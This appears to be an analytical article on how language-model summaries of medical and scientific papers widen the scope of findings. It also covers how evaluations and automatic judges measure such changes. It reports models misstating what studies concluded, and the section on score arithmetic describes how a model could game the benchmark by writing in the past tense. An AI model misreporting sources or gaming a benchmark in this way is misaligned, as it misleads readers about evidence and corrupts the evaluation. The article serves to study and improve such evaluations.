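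Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on rewriting sentences as news. Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 32% of cases, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15%, compared with 23% for its smallest version. Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better than a smaller Gemini model. More capable models don't seem to be systematically worse on this measure, though all of them still raise certainty in some cases.

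*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People rated model and human summaries without knowing which were which. The texts came from five collections, one of which pairs scientific papers with news-style summaries. On average, the raters scored human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. In overall rankings, human summaries beat each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

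These ratings don't measure scope separately. A rater could give a summary full marks for faithfulness without noticing that "was" had become "is", or could mark it down for an unrelated mistake. In the science collection, human summaries scored below the average of the five models when Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source paper. The human summaries scored better when claims were also checked against outside knowledge, because science writers had added true background that the papers didn't contain. A test that counts every departure from the source as an error would penalise such additions.

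Summaries can omit details that limit a finding. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in the medical newsletter *Trial Files*, used older OpenAI models to summarise abstracts of clinical trials, and a reviewer compared 96 of the summaries with their sources. With the prompt "Summarize this abstract", 92% gave the patient population correctly, but only 76% gave the comparison groups and 45% the sample size. A longer prompt that listed the required details raised these figures to 98%, 95% and 85%. The reviewer counted omissions as errors but didn't check how the conclusions were worded, so a summary could be marked correct on every item and still call the drug "effective and safe". Even so, models often seem to omit comparisons like the one with placebo that was missing from the dulaglutide summary, unless the prompt requests them.

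Two smaller comparisons with human experts had conflicting results on overall quality, and neither measured how broad the summaries' claims were. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 performed similarly to experts when summarising a consensus document on knee rehabilitation. It used only that one document, which consists of agreed advice and so offers little opportunity to turn a study result into a general claim.

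In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, two assessors compared human-written notes on articles with notes written by versions of ChatGPT, including ChatGPT-5. Both assessors found lower odds of errors in the human notes, though for one of them the difference was just short of statistical significance. ChatGPT was much more likely to comment on a paper's quality and context, although it had not been asked to, and some of those comments were wrong. In 6 of 15 notes, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" when the correct term was publication bias, which arises when some results are more likely to be published than others.

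## When is a broader claim unwarranted?

Whether a broader claim counts as a mistake depends on the standard. A summary fails the fidelity standard if its claim goes beyond the source. That claim can still meet the warrant standard if the available evidence, which may include many other studies, supports it.

A summary can meet either standard and fail the other.

| | The evidence supports the summary | The evidence doesn't support the summary |
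|---|---|---|
| **No broader than the source** | Researchers write that dulaglutide "was superior" to placebo over 26 weeks. The summary keeps the comparison and the period. | After one trial in 40 male students, researchers write in their abstract that "the drug improves memory". The summary repeats it. |
| **Broader than the source** | Researchers report more lung cancer among the smokers in one town. The summary reads "smoking raises the risk of lung cancer", which a large literature supports. | Researchers write that the drug improved memory in 40 male students. The summary reads "the drug improves memory". |

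Only the dulaglutide example is real. Both summaries on the right contain the same sentence about memory, which would mislead readers equally. Under a fidelity standard, the sentence is an error only if the model introduced it rather than copied it from the source. The summary about smoking also fails that standard, though believing it would leave nobody worse informed.

Sources often overstate their findings. Peters and colleagues found generalized claims in 285 medical articles, and in 251 of these the researchers neither named a nationality in the claim nor gave reasons to think that patients in other countries were similar. One team called its US trial "generalizable for all adults aged 30 years or older with COVID-19". Many of the 251 may still be sound, since nationality often doesn't affect how well a treatment works and researchers may have had reasons they didn't print. But someone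 who reads only a faithful summary can't tell which ones are sound.

Overstatement is harder to spot when it depends on a technical term. *Efficacy* means how well a treatment works under trial conditions, and *effectiveness* means how well it works in ordinary practice. *Significant Differences and Experimental Designs Do Not Necessarily Imply Clinical Relevance* covers ten antidepressant studies, and only three of the research teams explicitly acknowledged the difficulty of inferring effectiveness from efficacy. The review's list of potentially misleading sentences includes one stating that the efficacy of duloxetine "was demonstrated". That sentence is in the past tense and uses "efficacy" correctly, so it would mislead only readers who don't know the technical meaning.

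### Should a summary stay within its source?

Peters and Chin-Yee judge summaries by their fidelity to the source, on the grounds that someone who asks only for a summary hasn't asked for an inference. They accept that generalizing is essential to science and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. But they count an unrequested broader claim as a fault even if it is true.

A broader claim is hard to defend when a model attributes it to researchers who didn't make it. DeepSeek, for example, wrote "The study concluded that" before calling the procedure for blocked leg arteries "safe and effective". Later trials might show that the procedure is effective, but they wouldn't change what these researchers concluded.

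Matt Grawitch, who writes about AI and human decision-making, objects that the study counts both exaggeration and reasonable inference as errors, so it can't separate them. He also argues that abstracts are unusually restrained, so almost any rewording will look too broad beside them, and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary. He adds that researchers routinely generalize much further in their own Discussion sections.

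The point about restraint holds for medicine but not for science in general, since most of the general science abstracts already contained a generalized claim. Medical researchers do seem to generalize more elsewhere in their papers. In the 2024 review, which covered whole articles from the same four medical journals, an average of 56% of articles per journal contained a generalized claim, compared with 20% of the medical abstracts. This comparison is rough because the two samples cover different dates and types of study, and a whole article has more room for such a claim.

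However, restrained abstracts can't be the whole explanation, because Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries with full articles. The odds of a generalized claim were 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles, even though the articles are far longer and include Discussion sections. Grawitch discusses the comparisons with abstracts and with *NEJM Journal Watch*, but not this one.

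Neither side has evidence about what users expect from a summary. The *Journal Watch* summaries weren't reliably broader than the articles, so a useful summary doesn't have to broaden the findings. Still, Grawitch is surely right that some users want help interpreting results. A model can provide that help without misreporting the paper if it states the result first and then marks the inference as its own: "The drug beat placebo over 26 weeks. Other trials suggest that the benefit lasts longer."

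On the third objection, Peters and Chin-Yee concede that they didn't assess whether any claim was warranted. A test of fidelity doesn't require that, just as an editor can find a sentence that a translator added without knowing whether it is true. But the omission does weaken their warning about unsafe treatments, because that harm depends on the broader claim being false, and in their dulaglutide example it mostly wasn't. Grawitch recommends reading the study as an analysis of textual fidelity rather than of distorted evidence, and the data support that reading.

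Grawitch also tried Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization didn't reliably appear. Grawitch notes that this test is only anecdotal because it used one paper.

### What a scientific generic means

To judge whether a generic claim is warranted, we need to know what it means, and theorists disagree about that. Lemeire compares three accounts, and whether the title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" is warranted depends heavily on which one we accept.

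| Account | Meaning of the title | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel Cohen | Any American with an opinion on the matter probably overestimates mobility (a chance above 50%). | The share of individuals who overestimate |
| Bernhard Nickel | Some relevant mechanism leads at least some Americans to overestimate. | Evidence of the mechanism |
| Lemeire | Overestimating is one of the properties that make "Americans" a useful category for this research. | Whatever the research programme requires, here perhaps an average and a social cause |

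The psychology study with this title measured an average, not how likely any particular American was to overestimate. Its data therefore fit the title as Lemeire interprets it but don't establish Cohen's interpretation. Lemeire adds that the title would be false if a small group with extreme estimates had pulled up the average.

Lemeire sees several benefits in generic claims. They let scientists signal to colleagues which categories are worth studying, convey a good deal of shared knowledge in a few words, and leave open what nobody knows yet. For example, physicists can agree that sound waves carry gravitational mass before they have worked out the precise conditions. A quantifier might force them to be more specific than their knowledge allows.

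A psychologist who writes that "people" do something implies that people in general are the right category, which can mislead readers. Lemeire cites a study which found that 94% of a set of psychology papers used samples only from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, which differ from the rest of humanity in several respects. Lemeire also suspects that even experts sometimes read a technical generic as an everyday one, as outsiders do.

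A model can therefore copy a title word for word and still mislead, because the summary may reach readers the scientists didn't have in mind. The survey by Peters and colleagues partly supports this. Biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, but psychologists hardly differed from laypeople.

### When an average benefit hides individual differences

In medicine, a claim about an average can differ greatly from a claim about individuals. Suppose two painkillers are each suitable for the same 100 patients. The table shows how each drug would change each patient's pain score (0 to 100) compared with placebo.

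| Effect on the patient | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points less pain | 30 patients | 0 |
| 5 points less pain | 0 | 100 patients |
| No difference | 60 patients | 0 |
| 10 points more pain | 10 patients | 0 |
| **Average effect** | **5 points less pain** | **5 points less pain** |

For drug A, the average reduction is:

`(30 × 20 + 60 × 0 − 10 × 10) ÷ 100 = 5`

The two drugs have the same average effect, but drug B helps every patient slightly, while drug A does nothing for 60 patients and harms 10. "The drug reduces pain" fairly describes the average effect of either drug, but as a prediction for individual patients, it would be wrong for seven in ten of those taking drug A.

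Investigators can't fill in this table from an ordinary trial, because each patient takes either the drug or the placebo and no one sees how that patient would have done on the other. They can only compare the two groups, whose averages differ by 5 points for both drugs. *Statistical science* makes the same point about an ideal trial, in which the patients are a random sample and all take the treatment as instructed. Even then, a clear result in the treatment's favor shows only that outcomes would be better in aggregate if everyone received it, and some patients could still be worse off.

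The spread of the results gives a weak clue. Suppose pain scores on placebo have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a patient's response to the drug is unrelated to how much pain they would otherwise have had. Drug B would leave the standard deviation at 20, and drug A would raise it to about 22.5. With 100 patients in each group, chance variation would usually hide that difference. Investigators can learn more by giving each patient the drug and the placebo several times in turn, but this works only for stable conditions and treatments whose effects wear off.

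### Do generics help or harm in medicine?

Chin-Yee (2023) argues in *Generalizations in Clinical Trials* that common conclusions from clinical trials work as generics and carry a high risk of misinterpretation, or "slippage". For example, an investigator might say that Drug A "reduces pain" to describe a group average, and a patient might hear a promise of relief. Chin-Yee recommends avoiding generic claims about treatments in public contexts such as trial reports, but says doctors may still use them carefully in private with a patient. Chin-Yee later worked with Peters on the study of model summaries.

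The distinction makes sense because a doctor usually knows something about the patient and can correct a misunderstanding immediately. A chatbot's summary doesn't fit neatly into either context. The user can ask follow-up questions, as in a consultation, but the model may know nothing about the user, who may paste the summary into a leaflet or a news story.

Dutta (2024), in *Clinical reasoning and generics*, takes a more favourable view of generic claims. Dutta cites estimates that 80% to 90% of lifelong smokers never develop lung cancer, although 87.5% of lung-cancer patients are current or former smokers. "Smokers develop lung cancer" is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to most smokers, but Dutta argues that it is still useful to a doctor listing possible diagnoses, because the list should include dangerous diseases even when they are unlikely. Likewise, "diabetes leads to chronic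 kidney disease" draws attention to a serious outcome that about a third of patients with diabetes develop.

Dutta also argues that exact percentages wouldn't improve such reasoning. If a medicine caused heart failure in 50% of patients, a good doctor would monitor patients' hearts, and would probably do the same at 5% or 1%. At 0.000001% the doctor wouldn't bother, but the generic claim would no longer be appropriate either.

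Dutta's defence works for deciding what to watch for, but much less well for deciding what to prescribe. A doctor might monitor the heart whether the risk is 5% or 50%, but would be far more reluctant to prescribe the medicine at 50%. Doctor and patient also have to weigh the chance of improvement against side effects and cost, which they can't do if they know only that the medicine is "effective". The defence therefore covers warnings better than it covers the claims of benefit that model summaries often contain.

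Dutta more convincingly points out that a percentage doesn't automatically apply to an individual. If a third of patients with diabetes develop kidney disease, a particular patient's risk may be well above or below a third, depending on diet, medication and blood-sugar control. Restoring the number to a summary lets readers see how common an outcome was in a group, but they still need to know how closely they resemble that group.

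### What can one study support?

How far a single study can support a general claim depends first on how much the members of the category differ. Pure gold melts at 1,064 °C, and one careful measurement on one sample is strong evidence about all other pure gold because samples behave alike. Patients vary more in how they respond to drugs. If everyone responded similarly, as they do to drug B, a modest trial would justify a broad claim. A drug that helps only some patients, like drug A, would call for a narrower claim or a search for the patients it helps.

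A known mechanism can make up for a narrow sample. The physicists who concluded that sound waves carry mass derived the result from theory, which gave them reason to expect it of every sound wave without sampling widely. Medical researchers can reason similarly if they know how a drug works and have grounds to think the mechanism is the same in other patients. Knowing the mechanism in one population isn't enough. The medical review cites evidence that clopidogrel, which helps prevent blood clots, was less effective in Pacific Islanders, and that the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil was toxic more often in Black than in White patients.

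The textbook basis for a broader claim is a representative sample, which suits surveys. If researchers draw Americans at random and ask about social mobility, they can estimate what Americans in general would answer. Clinical trials rarely sample this way. Investigators recruit eligible, willing patients and then assign them to treatments at random, which makes the comparison between groups fair even though the participants may not be typical. In slides from 2022, the statistician Stephen Senn notes that random sampling features mostly in elementary courses and has "little if any relevance to clinical trials".

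If that is right, a critic who objects to a general claim because the trial's sample was unrepresentative also has to give some reason to think that the difference between the sample and the wider population changes the treatment's effect. The lack of thinner patients in the dulaglutide trial, for example, limits its conclusion if the drug works differently in them, but otherwise hardly matters. Adding more heavier patients wouldn't resolve this, because it would only make the estimate for heavier patients more precise.

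Repeating a trial in similar patients tests whether the first result was a fluke, while repeating it in different patients tests how far the result extends. Ten trials in male students would make a memory drug's effect on male students very credible, but would not establish whether the drug works in older women.

Even good evidence may support a generic without supporting a claim about everyone. In *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, Schiller (2022) argues that confirming cases justify belief in a generic rather than in a statement with "all". Schiller regards the step from cases to a generic as part of a reasoning instinct that is usually correct. Peters and colleagues, in their work on generalization bias, describe a similar automatic step as a source of error. The two views are compatible, since an instinct that is usually right in everyday life could still lead people to wrong conclusions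 from small trials.

If Schiller is right, a researcher may be justified in believing a generic claim even though readers will take it to cover nearly every case, as people did with the invented animals. In public writing, the evidence should therefore support what the intended readers are likely to conclude, as well as what the writer believes.

### Should researchers state their own limits?

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) observe that few papers identify a target population and even fewer justify treating the sample as representative of it, which leaves readers to assume the broadest possible claim. They propose that researchers state how far they expect their findings to extend by naming and justifying the target population in the discussion section of every primary research article.

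For the dulaglutide trial, such a statement might read, "We expect these results to hold for patients aged 10 to under 18 with type 2 diabetes and a high body-mass index. We have no evidence beyond 26 weeks." This commits the researchers to a prediction that others can test, whereas an ordinary limitations paragraph often warns only that results may not generalize. Simons and colleagues expect such statements to help other researchers sample the right population when they repeat a study, and to encourage tests of where a finding stops holding.

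The idea soon reached other fields. In SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017), an ecologist describes hearing about it from two colleagues who had been to a psychology meeting. Until then, the ecologist had tried only in the classroom to get limits on inference recognised.

Stating the target population in the discussion won't by itself keep researchers from overgeneralizing elsewhere in the paper, since many of the medical researchers who acknowledged limits generalized anyway. The abstract would need to state the population too, because a model that receives only the abstract won't see the discussion. Researchers could also name too wide a population, so reviewers would have to check their reasons for choosing it.

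Grawitch complains that nobody has defined a reasonable extension of a finding. Researchers partly answer this complaint when they state a target population they can defend. A summary of the dulaglutide result could change "was" to "is" and still stay within what the investigators were prepared to defend, as long as it applied the result to heavier patients aged 10 to under 18 and not to all "youths".

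## How should an evaluation detect and score a change of scope?

An evaluation should compare a summary with its source one claim at a time and record what happened to each limit, such as the patients, the comparison and the duration. Peters and Chin-Yee instead gave each whole text one label, generalized or restricted, and compared the labels. That kept the coding manageable for 4,900 summaries, but the scores are easy to misread. At least for the older models, they follow tense exactly.

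### The arithmetic of the score

Take ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the other 80 and narrowed 3 of the 20, which left 65 generalized summaries:

`20 + 48 − 3 = 65`

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20 from the 65 to get a net score of 45, which they report as 45%. Their counts for all 22 combinations of model and prompt fit the same formula. But 45% isn't the share of summaries that overgeneralized, and the same counts give several percentages depending on what one measures.

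| Question about ChatGPT-4o | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the share of generalized texts rise? | (65 − 20) ÷ 100 | 45 points |
| What share of all abstracts did it broaden? | 48 ÷ 100 | 48% |
| What share of restricted abstracts did it broaden? | 48 ÷ 80 | 60% |
| What share of generalized abstracts did it narrow? | 3 ÷ 20 | 15% |
| What share changed label in either direction? | (48 + 3) ÷ 100 | 51% |

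The 60% figure is the most useful for judging a model's tendency to broaden, because it excludes the 20 abstracts that gave the model no opportunity to do so. The percentages in the study's well-known range of 26% to 73% are net scores. LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 73% with the prompt that asked for accuracy. It broadened 73 abstracts and narrowed none, but only 80 could be broadened, so it broadened 91% of those it could.

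The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of 200 abstracts (20.5%) and DeepSeek broadened 29 of 100 (29%), so DeepSeek looks worse in the published tables. But GPT-4 Turbo's set included general science abstracts, and 108 of its 200 were already generalized. Among abstracts that weren't already generalized, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of 92 (45%) and DeepSeek broadened 29 of 80 (36%). The two sets of abstracts differ, so this comparison isn't clean either, but it removes the reason for thinking DeepSeek did worse.

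A net score also lets opposite errors cancel. Claude 2 broadened 10 abstracts and narrowed 13, for a net score of −3, though Peters and Chin-Yee list it as 0. Someone who sees the 0 could conclude that Claude 2 never changed the scope of a finding. The same can happen with human writers. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, annotators judged the news version of a finding more general than the paper's in 42.5% of pairs and less general in 28.5%. The net difference is 14 points, but annotators saw a change in 71% of the pairs.

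### How tense decides the label

For the four older models, in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of broadened abstracts equals the number that shifted from past to present tense, and the number of narrowed abstracts equals the number that shifted from present to past. For example, with GPT-4 Turbo and the simple prompt, 41 abstracts were broadened and 41 shifted to present tense, while 8 were narrowed and 8 shifted to past tense.

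This probably results from the definitions. A text counts as generalized if it contains a generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation. But generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations such as "should be considered" normally are too, so all three conditions effectively check for the present tense.

The breakdown is weaker evidence about quantifiers than it appears. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the most frequent change was from a quantified claim to a generic, but the row of figures behind this statement is labelled "non-generic to generic", and a claim can be non-generic just because it is in the past tense. In their three printed examples of this change, none of the original sentences has a quantifier such as "many" or "75%" in its subject, where their definition locates quantifiers. Two of the three, about bariatric surgery and enoxaparin, contain no figure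 for how many patients benefited or by how much. In the third, however, the abstract gave four effect sizes for climate disinformation, between −0.14 and −0.33, and ChatGPT-4 replaced them with the statement that disinformation "significantly undermines" people's beliefs.

How often models drop quantifiers is therefore unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee publish no breakdown by type for the six newer models, including ChatGPT-4o. But their public spreadsheets list every generalized conclusion they found, so another team could recode those sentences and count the dropped quantifiers.

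A model trained to do well on this benchmark score might learn to write in the past tense without otherwise becoming more careful. Two hypothetical programs show the problem. The first changes every past-tense result in an abstract to the present tense but keeps all the doses, percentages and durations. It would broaden all 80 restricted medical abstracts, for a net score of 80, worse than any model in the study. The second replaces every abstract with "The treatment worked." It would broaden none of them and get the best possible score, −20, while discarding nearly everything a reader needs.

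### Comparing claim by claim

A fuller procedure has six steps:

1. Split both texts into claims about results, and match each claim in the summary to the claim in the source that reports the same finding. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Dustin Wright divides the problem in a similar way: first find texts that discuss the same information, then measure how the information changed.
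2. For each pair, write down the population, quantity, comparator, duration, tense, hedge, causal strength and recommendation.
3. Mark each of these as kept, dropped or widened. Mark anything that makes the summary narrower too, such as a new hedge.
4. Search the rest of the summary for any limit that the claim dropped.
5. Ask someone who knows the field whether the evidence supports the wider claim, and keep that answer separate from the marks for fidelity.
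6. Count changes in both directions, and divide each count by the number of claims in which the change was possible.

The last step is to calculate a loss rate for each feature, counting only the source claims that include that feature. If 40 of 100 matched source claims give a duration and the summaries omit it for 30 of those, the loss rate for durations is 75% (30 of 40), not 30% (30 of 100).

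Scoring each kind of change separately also shows when a claim becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which a single verdict of "exaggerated" or "accurate" would hide. One example in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* starts from a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight with adolescents and unhealthy dieting. The version for the public changed "fathers" to "parents", "adolescents" to "kids", and the correlation to a cause. It also said only that the conversations "could" have this effect, so it expressed less certainty while making a causal claim about a broader population.

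LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary of the trial that compared aspirin with enoxaparin for preventing blood clots shows how the procedure works.

| Feature | Abstract | Summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis | hip or knee replacement | widened |
| Quantity | "significantly higher rate", no figure | "more effective", no figure | kept |
| Comparator | aspirin against enoxaparin | enoxaparin against aspirin | kept |
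| Duration | within 90 days | none | dropped |
| Tense | "resulted in" | "is" | widened |
| Hedge | none | "suggests" | added (narrower) |
| Causal strength | causal | causal | kept |
| Recommendation | none | none | kept |

The summary is broader in three ways and more cautious in one. It had little room to do worse on some of the other features, because the abstract's sentence had no figure or hedge to lose and was already causal. The abstract also defined the clots as those in the leg, above or below the knee, or in the lungs. The summary leaves out this definition, and the table doesn't record the omission. A clot in the lungs is much more dangerous than one in the calf, so an evaluator working with medical trials should probably add the outcome as a ninth feature.

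By comparison, a sentence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about genital herpes widened the tense and almost nothing else. The abstract said that shedding of the virus "was frequent" after a first episode, particularly in people with a primary infection, and declined during the first year. Claude wrote that it "is common" after a first episode and kept the references to primary infection and the first year. Under Peters and Chin-Yee's labels, Claude's sentence and LLaMA's each add one to the count of broadened abstracts.

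Step 4 could still change the verdict on LLaMA. Its sentence begins with "Overall", so it probably ends a longer summary, and an earlier sentence may have mentioned osteoarthritis or the 90 days. An evaluator who found either there should mark it as moved rather than lost. Moving a limit is a smaller fault than deleting it, but it is still worth recording because people often read or copy only the conclusion.

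The two sentences don't give enough information to tell whether the wider claim is warranted, so a specialist would need to judge. People also have these joints replaced for other reasons, such as a broken hip, and aspirin and enoxaparin might compare differently in those patients.

Some features need more than a yes-or-no score. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already have heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". Peters and Chin-Yee count this as a change from description to recommendation, but "supporting the use" already implies a recommendation. A scale with three levels (none, implied and explicit) would record a one-level change, from implied to explicit.

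### Can people agree on the marks?

A clear advantage of the simple labels is that coders agree on them. Peters and Chin-Yee reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.95. The average kappa was only 0.20 in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, where annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject judged which of two versions of a finding was more general, or whether they were equal.

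The two groups had different tasks. Coders can easily see whether a sentence is in the present tense, but to decide which of two findings is "more general" they must weigh several changes at once, some of which may point in opposite directions. The claim-by-claim procedure tries to combine the strengths of both tasks by asking narrow questions, such as whether the summary gives a duration. Agreement on these questions should be closer to the first figure than the second, though nobody has yet tested the procedure in this form.

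In pilot studies, the 2024 researchers asked each annotator to label causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism together. Agreement was very low, so they ran four separate tasks. An evaluation with eight features would probably have to do the same, with each coder checking one feature across many claims. That takes more time than giving each text one label, which is the main argument for automating some of the labeling.

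### Automatic detection

Several teams have built tools that do part of this task. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise generics, and Wang and Yu trained one to recognise causal claims. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) compares the main claim of a press release with the main claim of the corresponding paper's abstract. The 2024 researchers trained a model on their own labels to predict which of two findings is more general.

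The usual measure of accuracy is F1, which combines the share of a tool's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect tool scores 1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Tool | Question it answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues | Is this sentence a generic? | F1 above 0.97 |
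| Wang and Yu | Is this sentence causal, correlational or neither? | macro-F1 0.89 |
| Wright and Augenstein | Is the press release's causal claim stronger, weaker or the same? | macro-F1 0.61 |
| *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* | Which finding is more general, or are they equal? | macro-F1 0.47 |

The tools classify single sentences well but are much worse at comparing two, and evaluating summaries requires comparing them. This is partly because errors on either sentence can spoil the comparison. If a classifier labels 89% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it will label both sentences in a pair correctly only 79% of the time.

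Even the F1 of 0.97 should be interpreted with care, because about 79% of the sentences in that test were generics. If the F1 refers to the generic category, a tool that called every sentence generic would have scored about 0.88. Two people also checked a sample of the sentences the classifier had accepted as generic, and they labelled 87% generic, 5% not generic and the rest unclear. That check didn't measure how many generics the classifier missed.

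The tool built by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues would miss many generic claims in summaries of research. They wanted a large, clean collection of examples, so they looked only for present-tense bare plurals at the start of a sentence. That excludes "Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option", because its subject isn't plural. It also excludes "The study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective", where the generic has a singular subject and comes after "that". None of the nine summary sentences that Peters and Chin-Yee print as examples of broadening has the required form. A tool for auditing summaries would have to cover mass nouns and "that" clauses, and then check whether the source made the same generic claim.

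Wright and Augenstein come closer to a real evaluation because they used 663 matched pairs of abstracts and press releases that experts had already labelled. The press release exaggerated the abstract's findings in 144 pairs, downplayed them in 113, and matched them in 406. A tool that labelled every pair "the same" would be right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.25.

One model took both sentences as input and predicted directly whether the press release exaggerated. Another rated the causal strength of each sentence separately, from no relationship through correlation and possible causation to causation, and then compared the ratings. With the same amount of training data, the direct method scored 0.47 and the separate ratings scored 0.57, which rose to 0.61 with more labelled sentences.

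This supports recording features first and comparing them afterwards, as in the procedure above. The support is limited, as Wright and Augenstein acknowledge, because the experts' labels came from the same strength scale, which favours the second method. That method can also give the right answer when the ratings are wrong, as long as the press release is still rated higher. The models had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim ("causes") and the other a qualified one ("may cause").

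Tools of this kind check only causal strength. If a study reports that a treatment "lowered blood pressure" in men and the press release says the treatment "lowers blood pressure" in everyone, the tools detect no change because both claims are causal. Wang and Yu's classifier also can't detect when a summary turns an association into a possible cause, because it puts both in the same category.

The score for generality is low partly because people draw the distinction inconsistently, so a model can't learn it from their labels. The 0.47 is an average over five training runs, and the best run reached 0.57. That run was better at recognising when the public version was more general (F1 of 0.72) than when the paper was (0.49), so it would tend to undercount narrowing. Models that received only instructions and examples scored lower, at 0.22 to 0.33, but they were LLaMA 2 13B, Mistral 7B and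 Mixtral, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model from 2026 could do.

A different approach is to check entailment, meaning whether someone who accepts the source must also accept the summary. "Dulaglutide brings glycated haemoglobin below 7.0%" doesn't follow from a result about 51% of the patients in one trial, so a strict check should reject it. But the check would pass "in the trial, 51% of patients got below 7.0%", which does follow, even though it omits the age group, the dose and the 26-week period. A summary that narrows the source's claim often passes too, because a claim about some patients usually follows from a claim about all of them.

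Running the check in reverse, from summary to source, would expose the missing details, but almost every summary would fail because summaries are meant to leave things out. Many checking systems also give only a yes or no for whether the evidence supports a claim, so *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* uses a scale of 1 to 5.

Lists of suspicious phrases are easier to run but unproven. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe software for writing systematic reviews that scans for 12 fixed patterns of unsupported claims. They haven't measured how many such claims it finds or how many of its warnings are false.

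### Language models as judges

Evaluators increasingly ask a strong language model to compare a summary with its source. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to check a summary's claims this way, and includes finance texts designed to induce overgeneralization. Each contains at least three or four narrow claims, such as a 12% rise in the use of a digital tool among retail clients in one region during one quarter. Other texts, written to be easy to summarise, serve as controls. Because the evaluator chose the limits on each claim, a text search can check whether a summary kept "retail clients", without relying on judgment. Evaluators could do the same with invented trials.

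How a judge reads generics matters when no such list exists. Suppose a judge takes the summary's "enoxaparin is more effective" to apply to nearly everyone. If it takes the source's "aspirin resulted in more clots" to apply only to the patients in the trial, it will detect a large change of scope and flag the summary. If it reads the source just as broadly, it will detect no change and pass the summary. So reading generics broadly causes missed errors only when the judge also reads the source broadly.

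A language model used as a judge might detect a missing "may" but overlook a change from "was" to "is". In the survey by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave conclusions lower generalizability ratings when they were hedged, but the ratings hardly changed with tense. However, the models were rating single conclusions, which is a different task from comparing two texts, and explicit instructions to check the tense could well fix the problem.

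A judge can also pass a broadened claim because it is true. Abassy and colleagues tested twelve models on generics and found that acceptance depended most on whether the model considered the statement accurate. Whether the statement claimed too much had a smaller effect, and in several models it had none after controlling for accuracy. A judge that works this way might approve "dulaglutide is effective" from what it knows about the drug, without noticing that the abstract's claim was narrower. Abassy and colleagues gave their models isolated sentences without a source, so the risk for a judge that sees both texts is plausible but unmeasured.

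Evaluators can test a judge for both weaknesses before they trust it. They can take faithful summaries, make one change in each, such as deleting "within 90 days" or replacing "resulted in" with "results in", and count how many changes the judge finds. They can also run the judge on unchanged summaries to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Replacing the real drug's name with an invented one, as psychologists did with lorches, stops the judge from relying on prior knowledge of the drug. If the judge catches more errors with invented names, it was probably accepting claims because they were true, even though the source didn't support them.

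It may also help to have the judge list the population, comparator and duration in each text, and have a program compare the lists and give the verdict. A person could then check a disputed score in seconds, which is harder when the judge returns only "faithful: 4 out of 5".

Once the error rates are known, evaluators can correct for them:

`true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)`

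Suppose a judge detects 60% of broadened claims and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If it flags 30% of a model's claims, the true rate of broadening is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%.

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the model under test. If a second model also broadens 40% of claims but hedges them, the judge might detect only 40% of its errors. The judge would then flag 22% of the second model's claims, against 30% for the first, and the second would seem more faithful even though both broaden claims equally often. To rank models fairly, evaluators need to have people check a sample of each model's summaries by hand.

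## Does the same broadening appear in research reports, essays and edited papers?

Research reports written by AI agents often state conclusions that are broader or more certain than their cited sources support. A test of seven systems, published in October 2026, used a model as judge and found that 23% to 93% of the main conclusions needed a material correction, depending on the system and the set of questions. There is less evidence on essays and edited papers, and most of it concerns how certain claims are rather than how broad they are.

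### Checking one conclusion against many sources

A research agent searches the web, gathers documents and writes a long report with citations. Checking the report is harder than checking a summary of one paper, because a single conclusion may draw on ten sources that disagree. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Tiasa Singha Roy, Manya Wadhwa and Greg Durrett of New York University study an error they call smoothing. A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence. Some of the evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

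Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models for all five of its steps:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words and with any hedges and limits attached.
2. Search the full text of every cited document twice, once for evidence that supports the conclusion and once for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
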